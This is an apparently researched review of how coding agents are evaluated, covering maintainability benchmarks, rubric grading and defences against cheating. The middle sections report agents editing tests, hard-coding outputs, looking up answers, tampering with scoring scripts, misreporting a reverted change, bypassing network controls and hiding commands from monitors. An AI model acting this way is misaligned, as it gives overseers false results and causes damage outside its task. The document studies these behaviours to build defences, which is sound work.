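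It is also unclear whether erosion made the agents fail. The success rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but the later checkpoints may be harder, and no agent attempted them from cleaner code. The researchers did try a prompt that warned against verbose and over-engineered code, which reduced GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the model's strict success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main cause of failure over this many checkpoints, cleaner code should have helped. The prompt also left the rate of degradation largely unchanged for most models. The harm from poor structure may take longer than eight checkpoints to appear, or may fall mainly on human readers.

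*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that covers longer periods, built from the histories of real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and uses the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this up to 20 times. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a published release with 226.

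The score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of progress over the $N$ rounds:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the code passes as many tests as the later version, 0 if it passes the same number as at the start, and negative if it passes fewer. With $\gamma$ above 1, later rounds count for more. If one agent scores 0.5 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both average 0.5 when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 2$, the second agent gets 0.63. Chen and colleagues regard good later results as a sign of maintainable code, but the second agent may only have been slower to start.

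The benchmark's count of regressions, where a change breaks a test that used to pass, is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them on more than half. This is useful to anyone who plans to leave an agent in charge of a project, even if the regressions come from careless mistakes rather than poor design.

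Orlanski and colleagues object that benchmarks like SWE-CI start from code that people designed, so the agent never has to build on its own early decisions. They also object to deriving the requirements from tests. SWE-CI has the advantage of using realistic projects, while SlopCodeBench uses problems written for the benchmark. The newest evidence is a little more encouraging. In Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation of thirteen current models, maintainability rose with the models' general capability.

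### The cost of the check and the cause of a failure

Repeated extension is expensive. One pass through SlopCodeBench cost $296 with GPT 5.5 and $621 with Claude Opus 4.6, or about $8 and $17 per problem. On average, a checkpoint at the end of a problem cost 2.2 times as much as one at the start. The SWE-CI experiments used more than 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A company can afford this to compare a few agents. Using it as a training reward would require several more agent runs for every program the model writes, and the result would arrive only after they had all finished.

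A later failure is also hard to trace to a particular earlier decision. The agent making the later change may have misunderstood the new requirement or just been unlucky. In CodeThread, the two versions had different outcomes in 454 cases, and only the agent-written version succeeded in 35.7% of those. Each agent had only one attempt per version, so chance probably explains many of the differences in both directions.

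Patel and colleagues used a language model to try to trace individual failures to the changes in input checks and error handling. They linked the failing test to such a change in 20.6% of cases and could not isolate the cause in 74.4%. After eight checkpoints, there would be many more decisions that could have caused a failure. A team can get a better estimate by repeating the later change several times from each version, but this multiplies the work again.

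### Fixed rules and judgment

Fixed rules work well for formatting, banned patterns and exact duplication. A formatter either changes a file or leaves it alone. A linter can reject a call to a forbidden function, and a clone detector can reject a patch that copies 20 lines from elsewhere in the project. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, so a team can run them on every submission. It should usually apply them only to the lines that the patch adds or changes, because an old project may contain thousands of violations that the patch did not introduce.

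Even a duplication rule needs exceptions. Two countries may tax a product in the same way this year, but a programmer who merges the functions that calculate the two taxes will have to separate them again when one country changes its law. The team can let a reviewer overrule the duplication detector in such cases.

Code can also pass an analyser's rules without being readable, especially if its author optimises for them. In SWE-CI, code from 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the human developers' code on Pylint, but code from all 20 scored lower on the Maintainability Index. Kadam tested a method that repeatedly sends an analyser's warnings back to the model. This reduced the number of warnings, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. Model judges also make errors, but the disagreement is a good reason not to use a warning count as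 the only measure of quality.

Checking names takes judgment, as the misnamed `customers` list shows, and so does checking design and fit with the codebase. If an agent adds `unique_dict` to a project that already has `unique`, a clone detector may find no match because the two functions share almost no code, but a maintainer would ask why the project needs both.

The right design also depends on what the team expects to change. In the code-search problem, a general interface for parsing languages is worth building at the first checkpoint if the team will add five more languages later. For a script that will search Python files once, the same interface is unnecessary code that someone has to read. A reviewer can choose between the two designs only if the team explains its plans for the program.

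## Checking that the tests and environment were left alone

The checks for speed, security and maintainability assume that their results come from the team's own harness, unmodified. An agent that tampers with the harness can get a bad program accepted, and neither coverage nor the mutation score would show it.

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to R&D World, counting those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours,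 and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

### What a passing result can hide

Suppose a faulty version of `unique` returns `[1, 2]` for the input `[2, 1, 2]`, where the test expects `[2, 1]`. A team asks an agent to fix it, and the test then passes. The pass could hide any of four things:

| What the agent did | Example | Would better output tests help? |
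|---|---|---|
| Edited the tests or scoring code | It changed the expected output to `[1, 2]` | No, because it could edit those tests too |
| Found the answer in the environment | It copied the function from a later version of the project | No, because the copied function is correct |
| Fitted the code to the visible tests | The function returns `[2, 1]` for this one list and is still wrong for others | Yes |
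| Caused side effects elsewhere | It fixed the function but also deleted a folder of data | No, because tests of `unique` don't examine the folder |

Tampering means editing the tests or scoring code. Fitting the code to the visible tests is overfitting. It leaves the harness intact, and the function would fail a test with a new list. Copying the answer is neither tampering nor overfitting. It may not matter to a team that just wants a working function, but it makes the result useless as a measure of whether the agent can solve such problems. Side effects, such as unrelated edits, deletions and unapproved network use, can do damage that nobody tested for even when the program and the verdict are correct.

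CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, because a misunderstanding can distort a score as much as a deliberate trick, but a violation does not show that the model was dishonest.

### How often agents take shortcuts

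CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations, and people confirmed each successful case. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five by overfitting to the tests, and o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the project's code. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common. The search may have missed cases, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

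Answer lookup seems to have become more common since then. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real software issues. The model classified 63% of the successful fixes as retrieved rather than worked out. Most of these came from the public web and some from the project's stored history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

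The 63% overstates how much the lookups raised the score. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when the agent could no longer look them up, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. Even 14 points may be slightly too high, since the restrictions could also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

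*ImpossibleBench* avoids judging each case. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changes their tests to contradict the specification. One version changes a single expected output, while another adds an assertion that conflicts with an existing one. The agent is told to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the specification fails these tests, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output and 54% of those with conflicting assertions, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed output.

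Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. In every case, the model had written its code to satisfy the wrong assertion, and no submission contained an edited test.

These rates come from tasks that agents can't complete honestly. They are probably much higher than the rates on solvable tasks, though real test suites do sometimes contain wrong assertions.

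Instructions can considerably reduce how often models take shortcuts. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet 5.5 took a shortcut on 22 with the ordinary prompt, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 1 when told not to write special cases for the tests. Its success on the original, solvable tasks did not change. In *ImpossibleBench*, the strictest prompt lowered GPT-5's rate on LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting assertions from 92% to 1%, but o3 still took shortcuts on 33%. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person lowered GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting assertions from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A team should include such instructions because they take almost no effort to add, but it still needs safeguards for models that do not follow them.

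### Detecting code that fits only the visible tests

The usual remedy for overfitting is to hide some tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this with two other methods: a model judge that reads the final code and a check for changes to the test files. The study gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with test files they could edit, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

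Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, agents rarely hard-coded the expected outputs. Codex with GPT-5 did so in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none. Claude Code also submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of these problems. One such solution worked for small inputs but always printed 0 for large ones. On the nine ambiguous problems, the three agents hard-coded outputs in four, three and two cases.

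The three detection methods gave very different results:

- **Held-out tests.** Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were clear cheating, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Another three heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.
- **Model judge.** On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed nothing that the researchers knew of. On the ambiguous ones, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases.
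- **Edit detection.** This flagged six solutions, all from Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the test files after its program passed. In the sixth, it had changed the test script, but its program was correct anyway.

Held-out tests therefore added little to what the judge found. But the judge's figures are based on only 12 confirmed cases among 308 solutions, and the researchers reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. The programs were also short, which makes special cases easier to see.

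Held-out tests are more useful when they check something that the visible tests don't. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The benchmark reports the gap between the two pass rates:

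$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on visible and held-out tests grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, but size was a weak predictor (R² = 0.21).

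Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it clearly is, since one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that tries to build a working database and mishandles the combination of two features will also show a gap. Less capable models had larger gaps, which ordinary mistakes would also produce. A team deciding whether to accept a program doesn't need to know what caused the gap, because the program violates the specification either way. If the team also uses results on the held-out tests as a training reward, it will probably have to replace those tests from time to time, since the model can learn to fit them too.

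### Keeping the grader out of reach

Better tests don't help if the agent can change them, so a team should first put the scoring code where the agent can't edit it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents to improve three machine-learning models, with the scoring script in the agent's workspace. In about half of the runs, the agent tampered with the scoring without being told to. The tampering had no effect when the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the script outside the workspace.

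The "half" says little about current agents. The two language models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both tiny by 2026 standards. Two agent set-ups contributed equal numbers of runs, and the rate was 50% with both language models, so one set-up may have tampered nearly every time and the other hardly ever. The evidence on the defence is stronger. The researchers also ran scripted attacks on two routes to a false score, changing the scoring script and reading the test data during training. The results were the same in all 120 runs of each defence with each model:

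| Defence | Changing the scoring script | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | works | works |
| Score with a clean copy outside the workspace | fails | works |
| Block access to the test data during training | works | fails |
| Both | fails | fails |

Scoring outside the workspace made ordinary runs take 25% to 31% longer at the median.

Moving the scoring code is still not enough if the agent's program can falsify the results it receives. The grader usually has to run the submitted program, which could interfere with the tests running beside it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, which separates running a test from judging the result. For `unique`, one machine would receive the input `[2, 1, 2]`, run the function and send back the list it returned. A grader on the trusted side would compare that list with `[2, 1]`. Even a program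 that took over the test machine would have to send back the right list to pass, and the expected answer is never on that machine.

The researchers used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench gave the same verdict as the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks that the converting agents wrote. SplitBench accepted none, but this was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a converted task only if it rejected all its attacks. In a harder test, hostile agents could read the grading code but not the answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the remaining attempts exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none succeeded because of a flaw in SplitBench.

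So even a secure grader needs good tests. It also can't detect a solution the agent remembers from training or finds on a permitted website. Many of the tasks the researchers couldn't convert needed a running service or had a speed target, so a team would need another method to check the speed of `unique_set`.

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests completely reduced successful shortcuts to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented edits to the tests, but agents could still write special cases for the tests.

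### Restoring the tests and using a fresh environment

If the agent needs to edit files freely while it works, the team can replace the test files with a trusted copy before grading. This takes little effort and works well against direct edits. In CAISI's logs, five models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, for example to change expected outputs or skip failing tests. None of the edits succeeded because the scoring system had restored the files.

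Restoring the tests blocks any task that legitimately changes them. Suppose a team decides that `unique` should treat `Ana` and `ana` as the same item. An old test may expect both names in the result, so a correct program would fail if that test were restored. Gabor and colleagues point out that in ordinary work a developer should sometimes correct a wrong test. A reasonable compromise is to grade with the trusted tests and treat the agent's changes to them as a proposal, which becomes part of the trusted copy if a person approves it.

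Restoring the test files doesn't protect the rest of the machine, such as the test runner or a tool it calls. The team solves this by copying only the submitted work onto a clean machine and running the tests there, which leaves behind any altered tools, background processes and stored results. Each test may need its own environment. Houlamy and colleagues found a task in which the tests ran one half of a program before the other, so the first half could replace the second before it ran. Running each half in a separate environment prevented this.

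Grading on a clean machine doesn't help if the submission itself contains the tampering. DeepSWE, one of the two benchmarks the researchers converted, grades in a separate environment but applies the agent's whole patch there, including any new files that affect how the tests run. Houlamy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader to a clean container and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker in that experiment, which could read the grading code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

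The safest rule is to copy only the kinds of files that the task should produce, but this can also reject honest work. If the task is to install a package or configure a service, the required changes may be outside the folders that the team copies.

### Comparing files and logging access

A team can compare the files before and after the agent's work, and log which files and network addresses the agent used. The comparison can detect edits and deletions that a fresh environment would discard without detecting. The log can also show whether the agent looked up the answer, which leaves no trace in the files if the agent rewrites what it has read.

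Both are weak against overfitting, because the agent is supposed to edit the program. Ghosh used fixed rules to check the files and the log for signs that the agent had, for example, changed a test, read outside its folder, used the network or copied values from the tests into its code. The rules caught 27 of 55 shortcuts. They missed special cases that contained no value from the tests, such as a rule in its code that the agent had adjusted to fit the wrong assertion.

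The same rules flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, all for trying to use the network. An agent will trigger such a rule if it tries to install a common package, even though many tasks need one. The deleted test files in *EvilGenie* were also a kind of false alarm because, although the deletions were unwelcome, the programs had already passed.

The log has to be complete and inaccessible to the agent. Atinafu and Cohen recorded file access from inside the running program, which they note can miss files read by other programs it starts. A log kept by the operating system would cover more.

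A team can prevent answer lookup, rather than just record it, by blocking network access to all but a list of approved sites. Cursor allowed only software package registries. Agents may still be able to get around the restriction through an approved site. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks. The agents went through a package service they had permission to use, according to Houlamy and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's report.

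### Limiting the scope of edits

Agents can also do damage without trying to improve a score. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied failures during ordinary use. They collected 16,586 problem reports from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, filtered them with language models and confirmed 547 failures by hand. They rated 326 of these (60%) high or critical in severity.

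The most common failures were violating the user's explicit constraints, performing destructive operations such as deleting code or data (134 reports), and bypassing permissions (100 reports). In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. In another, an agent set up an oversized cloud database and duplicate services for a small dataset. The developer discovered this six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

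The study can't show how often such failures happen, because people don't report sessions where nothing went wrong and are more likely to report serious damage. It does show that the damage can be well outside what a test suite examines. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which are routine tasks for an agent.

A scope limit specifies which files the agent may change. When the agent repairs `unique`, the team might allow changes to one source file and reject a patch that also reformats 40 others. This catches unrelated edits and deletions in the project, but not a harmful change inside the permitted file. It also misses changes outside the project's files, such as a new cloud database. The team has to control those through the agent's permissions, for example by giving it no access to the company's cloud account.

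Permissions matter more than later checks when the damage is irreversible. A file comparison can show that a folder of data is gone but can't restore it, so the agent should work on a copy.

A narrow limit also blocks legitimate work. Renaming `unique` means editing every file that calls it, and a bug report may name one file when the cause is in another. The agent should be able to ask for a wider scope and explain why. Without that option, a limit meant to prevent unrelated edits may lead the agent to put an awkward workaround in the permitted file, making the code worse.

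### Reviewing the record of actions

Someone who reads the transcript of an agent's commands can see how it reached its solution. CAISI recommends reviewing these transcripts with the help of language models, because there are too many for people to read. A reviewer can notice a copied answer, a disabled check or an unapproved deletion without a separate rule for each.

How well this works depends heavily on the code. In *ImpossibleBench*, model reviewers detected 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a change can involve several files. In one missed case, an agent had to make Django prefer a new setting name over an outdated one. After a test that contradicted this requirement failed, the agent reversed its correct code, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this kept compatibility with older versions.

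Those reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Ghosh's reviewer, the newer Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 shortcuts on LiveCodeBench problems, while the fixed rules caught 27. This doesn't show that it would do equally well on larger projects. The reviewer also flagged 5 of the 202 honest runs. In three of these, the agent had written its code to pass a test that actually contradicted the instructions.

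Even a low rate of false alarms matters when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions contain a shortcut, and the reviewer detects 60% of them but wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest. It will flag 12 submissions with shortcuts and about 24 without. The rates come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a person should check a flagged submission before the team rejects it.

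The reviewer also needs a record that the agent can't edit. Ghosh showed why with a script that rewrote the transcript stored on the agent's machine, hiding two commands from a simple keyword check. A signed log on another machine still contained both commands. Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs, so the separate record is a precaution against something agents could do rather than something Ghosh observed them doing.

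A team can also ask the agent what it did. After each of the 55 shortcuts, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on its changes, and every report mentioned the special case. Before they were asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. Asking may stop working if the answers affect the reward. Ghosh cites research in which a model trained too much against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

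## Using people and models as graders

A judgment-based grader is a person or language model that rates code against written criteria. It can catch a misleading name or an unnecessary function that a fixed rule would miss. But two careful graders can disagree about the same patch, and one grader can give it a different rating the second time, so a team has to test the grader before relying on it.

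### Writing a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria and their weights. Suppose an agent has to make a report list each customer once, in a project that already contains `unique`. A short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| The report lists each customer once, in order of first appearance | 4 | yes |
| The patch uses the existing `unique` | 3 | yes |
| Variable names fit what the variables hold | 2 | no |
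| Comments explain only what the code leaves unclear | 1 | no |

A patch that fails a gate scores zero. Otherwise, if $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $p_i$ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A patch whose only fault is a misleading name scores 8/10. A patch that adds `unique_dict` scores 0, however good its names are.

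The wording of a criterion affects how much judgment graders have to use. Each grader must decide what "the code fits the project" means, but two people checking whether the patch uses `unique` will nearly always agree. An output test can check the first criterion in the table without any judgment.

The team must also decide what to show the grader. A grader shown only the changed lines can't detect that `unique` exists unless the criterion mentions it. Showing the whole project solves this but costs more. The author's name and the agent's own account of its work are best left out, because they can influence the verdict without being evidence about the code.

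A model often gives a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the score that counts as a pass. A sensible way to choose it is to grade patches that people have already accepted or rejected and find the threshold that best separates them. Strict thresholds compound the grader's errors. If a patch must meet ten criteria and the grader has an independent 3% chance of wrongly failing a good patch on each one, only 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of perfect patches pass. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes questions about large codebases, uses the strictest threshold, 1.0, and the top models pass 30% of the time, though some of the failures could be grading errors.

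The last step is to calibrate the grader by comparing its verdicts with people's on patches not used to write the rubric. The team should count false acceptances and false rejections separately, because if people accept 80% of patches, a grader that accepts every patch will agree with them 80% of the time.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's patch. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The grader then checks the patch along six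 axes:

| Axis | Method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Add hidden tests to the project and run them | all the tests pass |
| Regression safety (nothing else broke) | Run a shell command | the command reports success |
| Mechanical cleanliness (build, formatting and style checks) | Run a shell command | the command reports success |
| Test correctness | Run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code | the tests fail |
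| Scope | Check which files changed and by how much; sometimes a model checks where in a file | the changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality | A model reviews the changes against a written instruction | the model's score reaches a threshold |

Most of these methods are fixed rules. Cognition uses them wherever a program can decide the question and keeps model review for qualities such as readability and design.

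Each criterion is a blocker or a non-blocker. The maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails a blocker. Blockers include correctness but can also cover speed or scope. Non-blockers, such as style and type safety, only affect the score.

Hidden tests can reject a good patch for an open-ended task because it gives a function a different name from the one the tests call. For such tasks, FrontierCode uses a tool called mutagent, in which a language model adapts the tests to the patch, or the patch's code to the tests, before the tests run. This avoids some false rejections, but a model that edits the submitted code could accidentally repair a real fault. A team that copies the method should probably allow changes only to the tests and check that the adapted tests still reject a wrong solution.

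### Testing the agent's tests

Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code is a cheap check that they have something to do with the problem. Take the faulty version of `unique` that returns its items sorted, so that `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]`. An agent fixes it and might add any of these tests:

```python
assert unique([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]   # passes on the faulty version
assert unique([2, 1, 2]) != [1, 2]   # fails on the faulty version
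assert unique([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 1]   # fails on the faulty version
```

FrontierCode's check rejects the first test, which would have passed if the agent had done nothing. It accepts the second, although a function that returns `None` would also pass that test. A test can also fail on the old code for a reason unrelated to the bug. For example, a test that calls a function introduced by the patch will fail on the old code whatever it asserts.

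Mutation analysis can close most of this gap. The team makes mutants of the *fixed* function and runs the agent's tests on them. The third test kills the mutant that returns `None`, which survives the second test. The tests must also pass on the fixed function, because otherwise an assertion that always fails would get full marks.

### Two patches that print the same text

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The program prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to route them all through a new helper, `LOG_WARNING()`. The helper adds the prefix `warning:` and writes to standard error, the channel that programs use for problems. Some warnings run over several lines. Here are two ways to print one, with the message shortened and reworded:

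```cpp
// Version A
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";

// Version B
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error. Version A sends both lines through the helper, while version B sends the first line through the helper and writes the second directly. At present, the helper also writes to standard error, so both versions print this:

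```
warning: This removes the identifiers.
Other tools may need them.
```

Both versions print the same text to the same channel, so no output test can pass one and fail the other. The difference appears only when somebody changes the helper. If the team later changes it to send warnings to a log file, version A writes the whole message to the file, but version B writes only the first line there and still prints the second on the screen.

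Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote version B. One of the task's blockers requires multi-line warnings to use the helper, as they do in version A, so these patches scored zero. That is a severe penalty for a flaw that affects nobody yet, and another maintainer might have asked for a small correction instead. But the task was to route all warnings through one function, and version B only partly does that.

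The wording of the criterion matters here too. The criterion "Joins the lines with `<<`" would reject an equally good patch that passes both lines to the helper as one piece of text. "Every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()`" accepts either patch.

Once a reviewer has discovered this flaw, the team can write a separate check to enforce the rule afterwards. The check would replace the helper with one that writes to a file, trigger each warning and test whether any of the warning text still reaches standard error. This works because the check changes the program before running it, as a future maintainer might.

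### Trying to fool the rubric

Cognition tests each rubric before using it. The task's author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin also looks for ways to cheat, and any attempt that succeeds reveals a gap in the rubric. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. The rubric is too rigid if it rejects this solution.

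The bad solutions test the rubric in the same way that mutants test a test suite. They show which faults the rubric would catch, but only among those that the author or Devin thought of.

To calibrate the rubric, the task's author writes four more solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. This tests whether the rubric can separate good work from mediocre work. It is weaker evidence that other maintainers would agree with its scores, because the same person wrote the criteria and the solutions. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers also solve a random subset themselves. The most direct test of the benchmark's central claim would be to have maintainers decide whether to merge the graded patches without knowing their scores, but the announcement doesn't report such an experiment.

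Lu and colleagues report both that FrontierCode has an 81% lower *false positive* rate than SWE-Bench Pro and that it makes 81% fewer *misclassifications* than other leading benchmarks. These claims differ because misclassifications include false negatives. If an older benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches in a hundred and wrongly rejects 10, cutting only the false positives by 81% reduces total errors from 30 to 13.8, a drop of 54%. Both claims can be true only if false negatives also fell by 81%. The comparison is also out of date, since Scale Labs released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro in September 2026.

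### Current results

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. On 27 October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1, and it has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the additions concern thoroughness, meaning requirements an agent can infer from the task and the existing code. For example, if the task describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

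| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

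These figures are average scores, and an attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. An attempt that passes all the blockers can still lose points on other criteria, so the share of attempts that a maintainer would supposedly merge is at least as high as the average score. For Claude Opus 5.5 on version 2.0, that share is at least 45.5%.

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28. The new version therefore separates models better, but that doesn't establish that the rubrics match what maintainers want. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle flaws in the merged code. If so, FrontierCode's standard for "mergeable" is sometimes stricter than the project's own.

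Outsiders can't easily check the scores because Cognition keeps the tasks private. This makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but readers have to trust a company that sells a product in the same market. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page republishes Cognition's figures rather than replicating them. It also notes that the models run in different agent software, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so differences between models' scores may partly come from their tools. Cognition also reports each model at its best-scoring reasoning setting, which slightly favours models with more settings.

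### Whether model judges agree with people

The evidence suggests that language models are poor at predicting how readable developers find code. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 pieces of code that developers had rated for three earlier studies, published in 2009, 2012 and 2018. The conference version, *From Metrics to Models* (2026), reports that ten language models rated this code 1.4 million times under various prompts and settings. Their scores correlated with the developers' ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the developers' ratings. The models date from October 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

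Human ratings are also a noisy standard of comparison. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers rated 120 pieces of model-written Java code. Their ratings often disagreed despite guidance on what to consider, and according to the full paper, an individual's ratings in earlier studies correlated with the average rating at only about 0.5. A model judge's correlation should therefore be compared with 0.5, not 1. The Java judges, at 0.25, still fall well short. The near-zero result for Python could mean that the judges were poor, that the human ratings were too inconsistent to predict, or both.

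When the prompt included criteria from developers, the share of the models' assessments of Java test code that discussed the code's structure rose from 15% to 94%, but the scores also varied more. A model that mentions the right criteria may still weigh them differently from a person.

Another way to validate a judge is to make code worse on purpose and see whether the score falls. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) tested nine models this way, removing comments and replacing names with obscure ones. It concludes that models have potential for judging whether names and comments match what the code does, which structural metrics can't assess. However, repeating the same request gave different scores in 9.4% to 14.6% of cases. *Back to the Future* (2026) tests a new readability model both ways, comparing its scores with human ratings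 of 1,100 pieces of code and measuring how they change when code is deliberately made worse. The second test is particularly useful to a team with no ratings of its own, since it needs only code that the team already considers readable.

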